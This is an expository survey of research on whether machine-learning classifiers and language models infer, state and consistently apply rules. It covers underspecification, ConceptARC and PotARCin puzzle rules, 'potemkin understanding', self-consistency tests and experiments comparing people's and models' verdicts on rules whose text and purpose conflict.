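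The successful runs had not mastered grammar, since 66% is only modestly better than guessing. Some evidence suggests that the runs still used different strategies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some used syntax with relative success, while the others treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Later researchers found that the two groups' weights lay in separate regions of low loss.

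D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in several other applications. They trained the same system repeatedly, changing only the random choices, and compared the results on cases unlike the training examples. They call a training set-up underspecified if it could return many functions that do about equally well on held-out examples.

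Fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. These results show that the classifiers in each group were not interchangeable. They are weaker evidence that the classifiers used different criteria, because two classifiers could use the same signs of disease and still differ in accuracy on blurry images.

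An experiment on gender gives better evidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and each version's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how much closer each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. The versions gave gender different weights with little effect on their overall scores, much as the customer Fay might weigh loudness and size in several ways with little effect on her verdicts.

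The study distinguishes underspecification from cases in which the training data reward a shortcut. In an earlier case, doctors had drawn on skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. The ink could provide information that the rest of the picture lacked, so using it was the best way to match the labels. Every well-trained network should then acquire the same fault, whereas underspecification produces faults that vary from one training run to the next.

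Repeated training therefore gives an engineer a clue about which problem she has, though agreement between runs is harder to interpret than disagreement. In the restaurant example, the records fit dogs and disturbance equally well, but every run might still use dogs as the criterion if the network's design made them much easier to detect.

### Rules inferred from a few grids

A language model can infer a rule from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and can be asked to state it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the output grid and the rule for each puzzle. The puzzles came from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which is related to ARC but simpler and has 480 puzzles about sixteen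 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the demonstrations, or one that did not fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid for the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This also fitted the demonstrations, and it gave the correct grid.

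The table gives results for models that received the puzzles as text, used a medium amount of reasoning and could run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
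| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because, for almost a fifth of their correct grids, people gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the figure to 9%. If the rules for all of them were faulty, it would be 26%, close to o3's, though there is no particular reason to expect that.

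In 52% of the cases where o3 produced a wrong grid, its stated rule fitted the demonstrations but was not the intended one. Across right and wrong grids, o3 produced such rules for roughly 28% of the puzzles, and a little under half of these came with a wrong grid. There is no comparable figure for people's wrong grids, because the original experiment did not collect rules for them.

A model can also find the intended rule and still produce a wrong grid. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. It often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object.

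These figures depend on the researchers' judgement and on the models' own statements. Four members of the team independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of them agreed on about 85% on average. The stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of cases, which is some evidence that the statements are reliable, but a match cannot show which rule the model used if an intended and an unintended rule give the same grid.

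The results are also better evidence of a model's typical answers than of any fixed criterion. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, this time without Python. The overall shares of intended and unintended rules were stable, but only 54% to 56% of the rules, depending on the model, were classified the same way in all three runs. A model could infer the intended rule from a set of demonstrations in one run and a rival rule from the same set in another.

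The form of the input probably explains some of the unintended rules. The models received colours as digits from 0 to 9, while people saw coloured squares. A rule about "the largest colour" makes sense for digits, but a person looking at the squares sees no such order. Depth may cause a similar difficulty. In puzzles about which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom, 71% of the models' rules that fit the examples were unintended when the models worked from text. For one of these puzzles, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which happened to pick out the covered shape.

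In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The accuracy of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suggest that the model had become too closely fitted to the digits, but it might just find unusual symbols harder to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because the characters would stay familiar while any pattern in their order changed.

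More test grids for each puzzle can also expose a rival rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles from programs, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Of the openly available models they tested, the best produced 63% of the grids correctly, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Slips in applying the right rule could produce this gap, so it does not show how often the models inferred an unintended rule. A model that had the right rule for 70% of the puzzles, and slipped on one grid in ten, would get 63% of the grids right and solve all ten for about 24% of the puzzles (0.7 × 0.9¹⁰). To separate slips from rival rules, a tester would have to check whether a single alternative rule predicts the model's wrong answers on a puzzle.

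### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Beger and colleagues say that they do not consider the unintended rules incorrect. Like the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, these rules fit all the evidence the learner had. A defender of the models can argue that the designer should have included a demonstration that ruled them out.

This defence is weaker for word overlap, which 261 MNLI training pairs contradicted. Whether one sentence implies another also depends on what the sentences mean, not on what the people who collected the examples wanted. The defence is stronger for a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

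One reply is that a learner can use more than the demonstrations. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles around assumptions he considers close to innate in people, such as that scenes contain objects and that objects can be counted. If two rules fit, solvers should prefer the one that combines these assumptions more simply. Asking for "the rule" then means asking what a person would most naturally mean by the examples. A learner that offers a strange alternative has misjudged what the designer meant, though it has made no logical error.

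Two studies suggest that people share such expectations. Beger and colleagues found that 91% of the human rules they could classify were the intended ones, although all of these came from people who had produced the correct grid. Mondorf and colleagues asked someone who had not designed their new puzzles which of the sixteen concepts each puzzle was about, and the answer matched the intended concept for 96.75% of them. That was only one person, and recognising that a puzzle is about counting is easier than stating its exact rule.

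The reply is less convincing when people and models receive the examples in different forms. What counts as simple depends on the terms available, and sorting by colour number is simple for a system that works with digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they saw the digits, though nobody has tested this. This possibility does not undermine their main claim that a high score on the digits does not show that a model reasons with the ideas the puzzles were meant to test.

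Designers can also intend a rule that nobody should be expected to find. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a program that extended one ARC puzzle to wider grids. The extension fitted the demonstrations, but a solver had little reason to infer it. A different answer is therefore a mistake only if other people could work out from the examples what the designer meant.

Even then, how much a mismatch matters depends on what the system is for. Beger and colleagues note that unhumanlike reasoning may be desirable in science, for instance to find new patterns in protein sequences. A restaurant owner would usually want a classifier to treat new cases as people would expect. But people's expectations do not settle the cases on which Ana and Ben disagree, so the owner would have to add examples of a guide dog and a monkey, labelled as she wants.

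## Do language models apply the rules they state?

Instead of training a classifier, the restaurant owner could give a language model her notice and ask it to explain the rule. If a new waiter told her the notice covers pets but not assistance animals, she would expect him to let Derek in with his guide dog. Whether she should expect the same of a model depends on how often models that state a rule correctly also apply it correctly.

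Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether language models apply the rules they state in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They call a set of questions a keystone if only people who have understood a concept would answer all of them correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. Each of those wrong answers is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

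In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked separately about the two words, it seemed to recognise that they do not rhyme.

More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h contains all the interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that:

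if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In Goldman and Kearns's terms, a keystone is a teaching sequence for f\*, with people's interpretations as the candidate set. It can be short if people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and will probably reveal the mistake when defining the word. But a test that excludes every human misunderstanding may not exclude one that only a model could have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of models if models and people have the same possible interpretations, though it would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.

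### Correct definitions and wrong answers

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 each defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct.

When a model defined a concept correctly, it then did three kinds of task. In classification, it had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met extra constraints, such as including a particular word. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in each task. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, of whether models agreed with their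 own examples.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Disagreed with own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

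Overall, the models were wrong on 27.5% of the classifications, 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the edits. About four fifths of the edits were in game theory, so the editing figure mostly reflects nine concepts from that field.

Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification results on a different scale. Someone who guessed would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so they double the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. Their overall "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification therefore means 27.5% wrong answers. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall rate, but its figures for the seven models still average 0.55.)

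A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to read, and offers a table with all the rates halved. Halving is right only for the classification rates, because the researchers had not doubled the others. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of 1 for generation in game theory means that it failed with all nine concepts.

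### Would people do better?

The researchers did not give the same tasks to people. They assume that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If that is true of even a few people, a correct definition is not a keystone, and a model that can define a concept but not use it has failed in a way that some people do too.

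Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think people who understood the concept would not make. But they chose the examples to illustrate this, so the examples don't show how often people would fail. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further classifications. This is evidence that the errors aren't due only to the test being too short, but it doesn't replace a comparison with people.

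Some of the tasks would probably be hard for people too. One was to construct a game in which two players have three options each and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. A student could understand this definition and still miscount the outcomes. Calculation errors might therefore explain some of Gemini's nine failures.

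The reliability of the labels also varied. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for classification in game theory, and a computer program checked the games that models generated. For psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists, hired through a freelancing website, judged whether each writer showed a particular bias, and the majority answer became the label. The paper doesn't report how often the three agreed. If each psychologist was independently right 80% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time (1 − 0.8³ − 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and a model that made no mistakes would be marked wrong in those cases.

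DeepSeek-R1 got 9% of the classifications wrong in game theory and 41% in psychological biases. It may have understood game theory better, but disputable labels could account for part of the difference. Despite these criticisms, the LessWrong post describes the study as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would fail less often. That guess is plausible for rhymes and haikus, but less obviously so for Pareto optimality.

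### A different criterion or no stable one?

A model that misapplies a concept might be using a different criterion consistently, like the person whose haikus all have a line of eight syllables. It might instead apply the concept differently from one occasion to the next, which Mancoridis and colleagues call incoherence. To distinguish the two, they asked nine models (the seven in the table and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its own texts and asked whether each was an instance.

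On average, the models were inconsistent on 11% of the examples, which is doubled to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconsistent on almost a third. In game theory, Claude's judgements contradicted its intentions 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

DeepSeek-R1's classifications contradicted its own examples only 2% of the time, yet it got nearly as many classifications wrong as GPT-4o did, so this kind of incoherence can't explain most of its errors. A consistent misunderstanding of the concepts could explain them, because R1 would generate examples that fitted its own criterion and later classify them as correct, but its classifications would still differ from the experts'.

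But a low incoherence score is weak evidence of a stable misreading, since a model can choose easy examples. Someone who decided cases like Derek's by tossing a coin would still offer Joe's unruly dog as a clear violation of the notice and recognise it as one the next day, just as Ana and Ben would. To show that R1 had a stable misreading, a tester would need to find a rival criterion that predicted its wrong answers, as Brown and VanLehn required for pupils' bugs. Mancoridis and colleagues do not report such a test.

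A high score can also mislead. A model contradicts itself if it tries to write a Shakespearean sonnet, fails, and then labels the result as not being one, but that label is correct. Many people can recognise a sonnet without being able to write one.

The researchers also devised an automated test that needs no expert labels. They gave each model questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions on many subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded both versions in separate prompts. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer.

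In this test, 31% of the grades were unexpected (a rate of 0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. A model that rejects an answer it meant to be right must have made a mistake in either answering or grading, but the test doesn't detect a wrong answer that the model then approves.

The argument gives a lower bound on mistakes, but some mistakes are slips, and people who understand their subject also overlook subtle errors in their own work. A model that approved every answer would score 1, the same as guessing, because half of the answers were supposed to be wrong. Leniency could therefore explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.86 on this test but an incoherence score of only 0.09. Separate grades for right and wrong answers would help to check this, but the paper does not report them.

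### Self-consistency in later models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the idea of asking a model to judge its own work, but did not repeat the test of 32 concepts. They tested ten models, most of them released in 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large. The models themselves named the concept behind each question in a set drawn from five collections, which produced 491 concepts.

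Self-consistency here is agreement between a model's answers when it uses one concept in two roles. In each of twelve tests, the model produces a text with some property and then judges whether the text has it. Because guessing gives different rates of agreement on different tests, the researchers adjust the observed rate p for the chance rate p₀:

adjusted agreement = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. The averages across models for the ten tests with a yes-or-no judgement were as follows.

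| What the model had to produce | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |
| A valid example of the concept | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| An example with a list of true attributes | 89% | 0.78 |
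| An example with at least one false attribute | 96% | 0.91 |
| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |

The other two tests used multiple-choice questions. In one, the model rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new version. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 30%, with standard errors of 12 or 13 percentage points.

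Random variation does not explain most of the disagreements. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, the most common result for each test appeared in an average of 92% of its runs. But a stable disagreement does not necessarily mean that the model changed its criterion for the concept. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a football stadium as an example of one concept and listed its attributes, including being "strategically important". It then answered that the line did not have them all. It may have applied a stricter threshold for importance when judging the example than when writing it.

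Mistral Large accepted about 82% of its valid examples but agreed that only 28% of its invalid examples were invalid. Models were asked whether a text was "an invalid example" of the concept, and a model might answer "no" because the text is not an example at all. The test of incomplete reasoning has a similar problem. If a model failed to leave out a necessary step as intended and gave a full justification, it would be right to deny that the reasoning was incomplete, but the test would still count this as inconsistency.

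Both studies tested GPT-4o, with very different results. It was the least coherent model in the 2025 study, but in the later one its answers were almost perfectly consistent with each other on several of the tests about examples and attributes. The later study used different concepts and prompts, and left out multiple-choice questions that the model had answered incorrectly. A model's self-consistency score on one set of tests therefore may not carry over to other concepts.

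### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Self-consistency is useful when a model has to check its own work, but a model that consistently applies the wrong criterion will approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for a connection between self-consistency and mistakes in medicine. They used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in conversations with patients. In one, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model focused on anxiety instead of giving urgent safety instructions first. They measured how often each model repeated these mistakes for 49 medical concepts, such as triage and asthma. They left out Gemini 3 Pro because its developer had withdrawn access to the preview.

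The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. In their regression, the coefficient on self-consistency was 1.116. If two models had the same exam accuracy but one scored 0.2 higher on self-consistency, that model would have about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^(0.2 × 1.116) ≈ 1.25). If the less consistent model repeated half of the mistakes, the other would repeat about 56%.

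This result is fragile. It depends on differences between nine models, which may differ in many other ways, such as answer length. When the researchers compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, so a model's self-consistency on a concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers allow for similarities within each model and each concept (p = 0.24).

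Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that the link holds between models and not within them, and that their data can't establish a cause, so the result doesn't show that consistency makes models worse. They recommend using the scores to decide which models need outside checking. The result also gives anyone trying to identify a model's criterion a reason not to treat self-consistency as a sign of correctness.

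### Rules written as programs

In these studies, someone had to decide what a definition implied for each example. Beger and colleagues avoid this in *PotARCin* by asking models to state the rule of an ARC puzzle as a program, which a computer can then run on any grid. They tested five models released in early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) on 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones.

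Besides writing the program, each model had to use the rule to classify five pairs of grids as following it or not, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. The model started each task in a new conversation with only the puzzle's demonstrations.

On the public puzzles, the models produced the correct grid in the ordinary ARC test 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five new tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On the new puzzles, they passed all five tasks 1% to 8% of the time. Requiring a model to pass all five tasks explains part of the drop, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

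In the comparison most relevant to stated rules, Beger and colleagues used only programs that were correct on the puzzle's own examples, and checked whether the model's other answers agreed with them. On the public puzzles, the two agreed in 99.1% of cases when the other answer was right, but in only 21.1% when it was wrong. On the new puzzles, they agreed in 17.1% of cases when the other answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have written down correctly.

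The figures are low partly because of the method. Most of the wrong answers count as wrong because they conflict with the puzzle's official program. If the model's program gave the same output as the official one on every grid, all of those answers would conflict with it too. Agreement is above zero partly because a program can fit a puzzle's few examples and still differ from the official one on other grids. The researchers also rejected created pairs that copied a demonstration, although such pairs can fit both programs.

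A more informative measure is therefore how often a model with a correct program gave a wrong answer elsewhere. The following totals for the five models together come from the counts that Beger and colleagues publish for the public puzzles.

| Task | Answers | Wrong | Wrong answers that agreed with the model's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a pair | 14,730 | 7% | 5% |
| Creating a pair | 2,948 | 16% | 37% |
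| Finding an input | 2,948 | 10% | 52% |

Across all answers, right and wrong, models contradicted their own correct programs in about 8% of cases. So models do sometimes state a rule without using it, but much less often than one might infer from the 21.1% agreement figure.

The models also never saw their programs while doing the other tasks, so they had to work out the rule again from the demonstrations and could have inferred a different one. In the earlier study of ConceptARC by Beger, Yi and others, models stated rules of the same type in all three runs only a little over half of the time. A model whose answers don't match its program may therefore have settled on a different rule for each task, rather than failed to apply the rule it stated.

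Variation between runs seems to account for many of the failures. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested it ten more times on each, with new grids where possible. It failed at least once on 15 of them. Repeating a single task five times exposed a failure in 20.2% of trials, only slightly less often than trying the five different tasks once each, which exposed one in 25.5%. The amount of reasoning also matters, and the models mostly ran at low settings. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on 37.6% of the puzzles with reasoning on and 21.8% with it off.

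Beger and colleagues also warn that a pair of grids that the official program rejects may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how often this matters. When models worked backwards to an input and the official program rejected their answer, their own program accepted it about half of the time. In those cases, the model may have applied the rule it stated, which differed from the official one on an unusual grid.

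The same explanation accounts for few of the classification errors, because only 5% of them agreed with the model's program. For an alternative rule to explain the rest, the model would have had to write one rule and classify by another. A tester could check for this by showing the model its own program and asking it to classify the same pairs again. If the errors disappeared, the model had probably inferred a different rule the first time. If they remained, the model would be having trouble applying a rule it had been shown, as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1 did when Barman and colleagues gave them a written procedure for addition.

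## Do people and models apply the same written rule alike?

A model that must infer a rule from examples may infer a different one each time. A tester can avoid this by giving people and models the same written rule and comparing their verdicts. Many such experiments use cases in which a rule's text and its purpose support different verdicts. Legal philosophers associate this contrast with a 1958 dispute between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller.

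Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who emphasised how often legal rules fail to settle a case. Hart thought they had focused too much on difficult appeals. In his view, a rule has a core of clear applications, such as an ordinary car, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as a tricycle. A judge can apply the rule to a car just by knowing what "vehicle" means, but must consider the rule's aim to decide about a tricycle.

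Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked what Hart would say about a Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Opponents who find it ugly appeal to the ban on vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller doubted that this settled the matter. He argued that we never apply a rule without some idea of its purpose, and that a noisy car seems an easy case only because we would exclude it whether the rule was meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people out walking.

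An ordinary car therefore does not show which criterion someone is using, because people who go by the word "vehicle", by noise or by safety will all exclude it. The memorial truck separates these criteria because it is a vehicle but makes no noise and endangers nobody. A defender of Hart can reply that the memorial does break the rule but that the town should make an exception for it. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell writes that most legal theorists appear to side with Hart, but that Schauer's article changed the reviewer's mind in favour of Fuller.

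### Text and purpose in people's verdicts

Flanagan and colleagues ran six experiments on how people who are not judges decide such cases. The 2,473 participants were law students in Ireland and online workers. They read a written rule and its purpose, then judged whether someone had violated the rule. In a text-only case, such as Derek's visit with his guide dog, the person goes against the rule's text but not its purpose. A purpose-only case, such as Bill's visit with his monkey, is the reverse.

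In the first experiment, 127 students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had violated the rule. Some read about rules with a decent purpose and others about the same rules with an immoral one. For example, a king imposed a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The average ratings were as follows.

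| The person went against | Decent purpose | Immoral purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither text nor purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Text only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Going against the rule's text raised the average rating by about 2.6 points, whether the rule's purpose was decent or immoral. Going against the purpose raised it by 2.0 points when the purpose was decent, but by only 0.35 points when it was immoral, an increase that was not statistically significant. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people depart from a rule's text mainly because of their own moral judgement rather than out of deference to the rule-maker's aims.

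Ben, described as going by the purpose of the "No Dogs Permitted" notice, might be going by what the owner wanted to prevent or by whether a visitor behaved badly. Bill's visit doesn't show which, because bringing a naughty monkey to a restaurant is both bad behaviour and something the owner wanted to prevent. A rule with an immoral purpose can separate the two criteria, and the students' answers about such rules suggest that they relied on moral judgement. When the researchers took account of whether participants thought the person had done "a bad thing", the difference between decent and immoral purposes disappeared. However, participants answered that question after giving all their verdicts, so some may have disapproved of the conduct because they had already called it a violation.

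In the second experiment, the researchers kept the text and purpose the same and varied how blameworthy the person was in other ways. In one version, a blind man took good care of his guide dog. In another, he carried it in an uncomfortable carrier after its operation. Ratings for the text-only cases averaged 2.60 for people who behaved well and 4.37 for those who behaved badly. Participants may have used the question about the rule to express blame, so the third experiment asked about blame and the rule separately, with several questions on each. The difference for text-only cases fell from 1.77 to about 0.7 points. The participants and the questions had both changed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the way people read the question explains some but not all of the effect.

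Flanagan and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to decide quickly. In their fourth experiment, 359 people answered yes or no to whether someone had violated a rule, either within 4 seconds or after waiting at least 15. When the person had broken the rule's text but not its purpose, 67% of delayed answers and 52% of hurried ones were yes. When the person had gone against the purpose but not the text, the figures were 26% and 43%. Hurried people were therefore more likely to depart from the text in both kinds of cases.

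Random guessing would also move both figures towards 50%. But for guessing to reduce 67% to 52%, nearly nine in ten of the hurried answers would have to be guesses. The share of "yes" answers in cases that went against both text and purpose would then have fallen from 96% to about 55%, but it fell only to 94%. People might still have guessed only when text and purpose conflicted, though the sixth experiment gives some evidence against this. For rules whose purpose was easy to infer, and when the story mentioned that the person knew that purpose, delayed participants rated text-only cases as clearer violations than purpose-only cases, by 0.44 points on a four-point scale. Hurried participants rated purpose-only cases higher, by 0.35 points, a reversal that guessing would not produce.

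In the fourth experiment, the delayed participants also saw the whole case again and had to explain their answers in writing, so either of these, rather than the delay, may have made them follow the text more closely. Having to justify a verdict might encourage people to rely on the text because it is easier to cite than a moral reaction.

### The same rules put to language models

Nunes and colleagues tested thirteen language models on cases of this kind in five experiments. Earlier research had found that models' verdicts closely matched people's, but the cases were already online, so the models might have memorised them or the published results. For the first experiment, the researchers therefore wrote new versions of sixteen cases, four for each of four rules about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. In the new restaurant story, the notice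 reads "Dogs are forbidden", Louis brings a well-behaved service dog and Paula brings a squawking parrot. The researchers had 115 people and repeated runs of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 each rate either the old or the new versions. All four models' training data predated the new versions.

The rule's text and its purpose both affected how people and every model rated the cases, new and old. This is good evidence that the models weren't just repeating stored answers to particular stories. They could still have relied on a more general kind of memory. Louis and his service dog closely resemble Derek and his guide dog, so a model that had learned how people respond to that type of story could apply the pattern to Louis.

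People gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones (2.78 points against 3.08 on a seven-point scale), and all four models changed in the same direction. Nunes and colleagues had expected no difference, and they regard the shared change as evidence that the models respond to subtle differences that people also notice. It suggests that something in the new stories affected both, perhaps that a squawking parrot is a more obvious nuisance than a naughty monkey. But the change in people's ratings was small, and the four models' results are not independent of one another, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

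The second experiment used four newer and mostly smaller models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. By then the new cases were online too, so the experiment mainly tested whether the results depended on presentation. The researchers varied the introductory instructions and sometimes reversed the rating scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". If a model gave certain stories high numbers regardless of what the numbers meant, its judgements would have appeared to flip when the scale was reversed. The changes affected the ratings, but text and purpose still influenced every model's judgements in the expected direction.

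The researchers then averaged the ratings for each case and calculated the correlation between each model's averages and people's. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match. Across all combinations of model, instructions, scale and set of cases, the median correlation was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.78.

### Telling a model to hurry

Nunes and colleagues also used Flanagan and colleagues' cases to test whether models would react to time pressure. After each case, they reminded the model either that it had only 4 seconds to answer or that it had to reflect for 15 seconds. The reminders could not change how long the model had to process the case, because it produced a single number either way. The researchers reasoned that a model copying published results would rely more on the rule's purpose when told to hurry, as people had, but that a model with a good grasp of the rule would give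 the same answers under either reminder.

The reminders had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. The table shows how often people and the other two models in the first group classified the rule as broken.

| | Text only, hurried | Text only, delayed | Purpose only, hurried | Purpose only, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 67% | 43% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 46% | 49% |
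| Claude 3 Opus | 89% | 98% | 18% | 24% |

In the text-only cases, Gemini's answers changed much as people's did, and Claude's changed in the same direction. In the purpose-only cases, Gemini's answers barely changed, and Claude's changed in the opposite direction from people's. Neither model had simply copied the human results, but reacting differently from people to an irrelevant reminder doesn't show the competence the researchers were looking for either.

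The four newer models had a lower median correlation with people's averages, at 0.78. When told to reflect, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, which the researchers accept may be a sign of memorisation. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 changed in the opposite direction, giving more weight to purpose. These effects often disappeared when the instructions or the scale changed, but the effects of text and purpose did not.

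A model's reaction to the reminder can have another explanation. Some of the instructions described the newer models as participants in a psychological study. A model might reasonably treat this as a request to answer as a hurried participant would. If so, its reaction would show neither memorisation nor a poor grasp of rules, because it would be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

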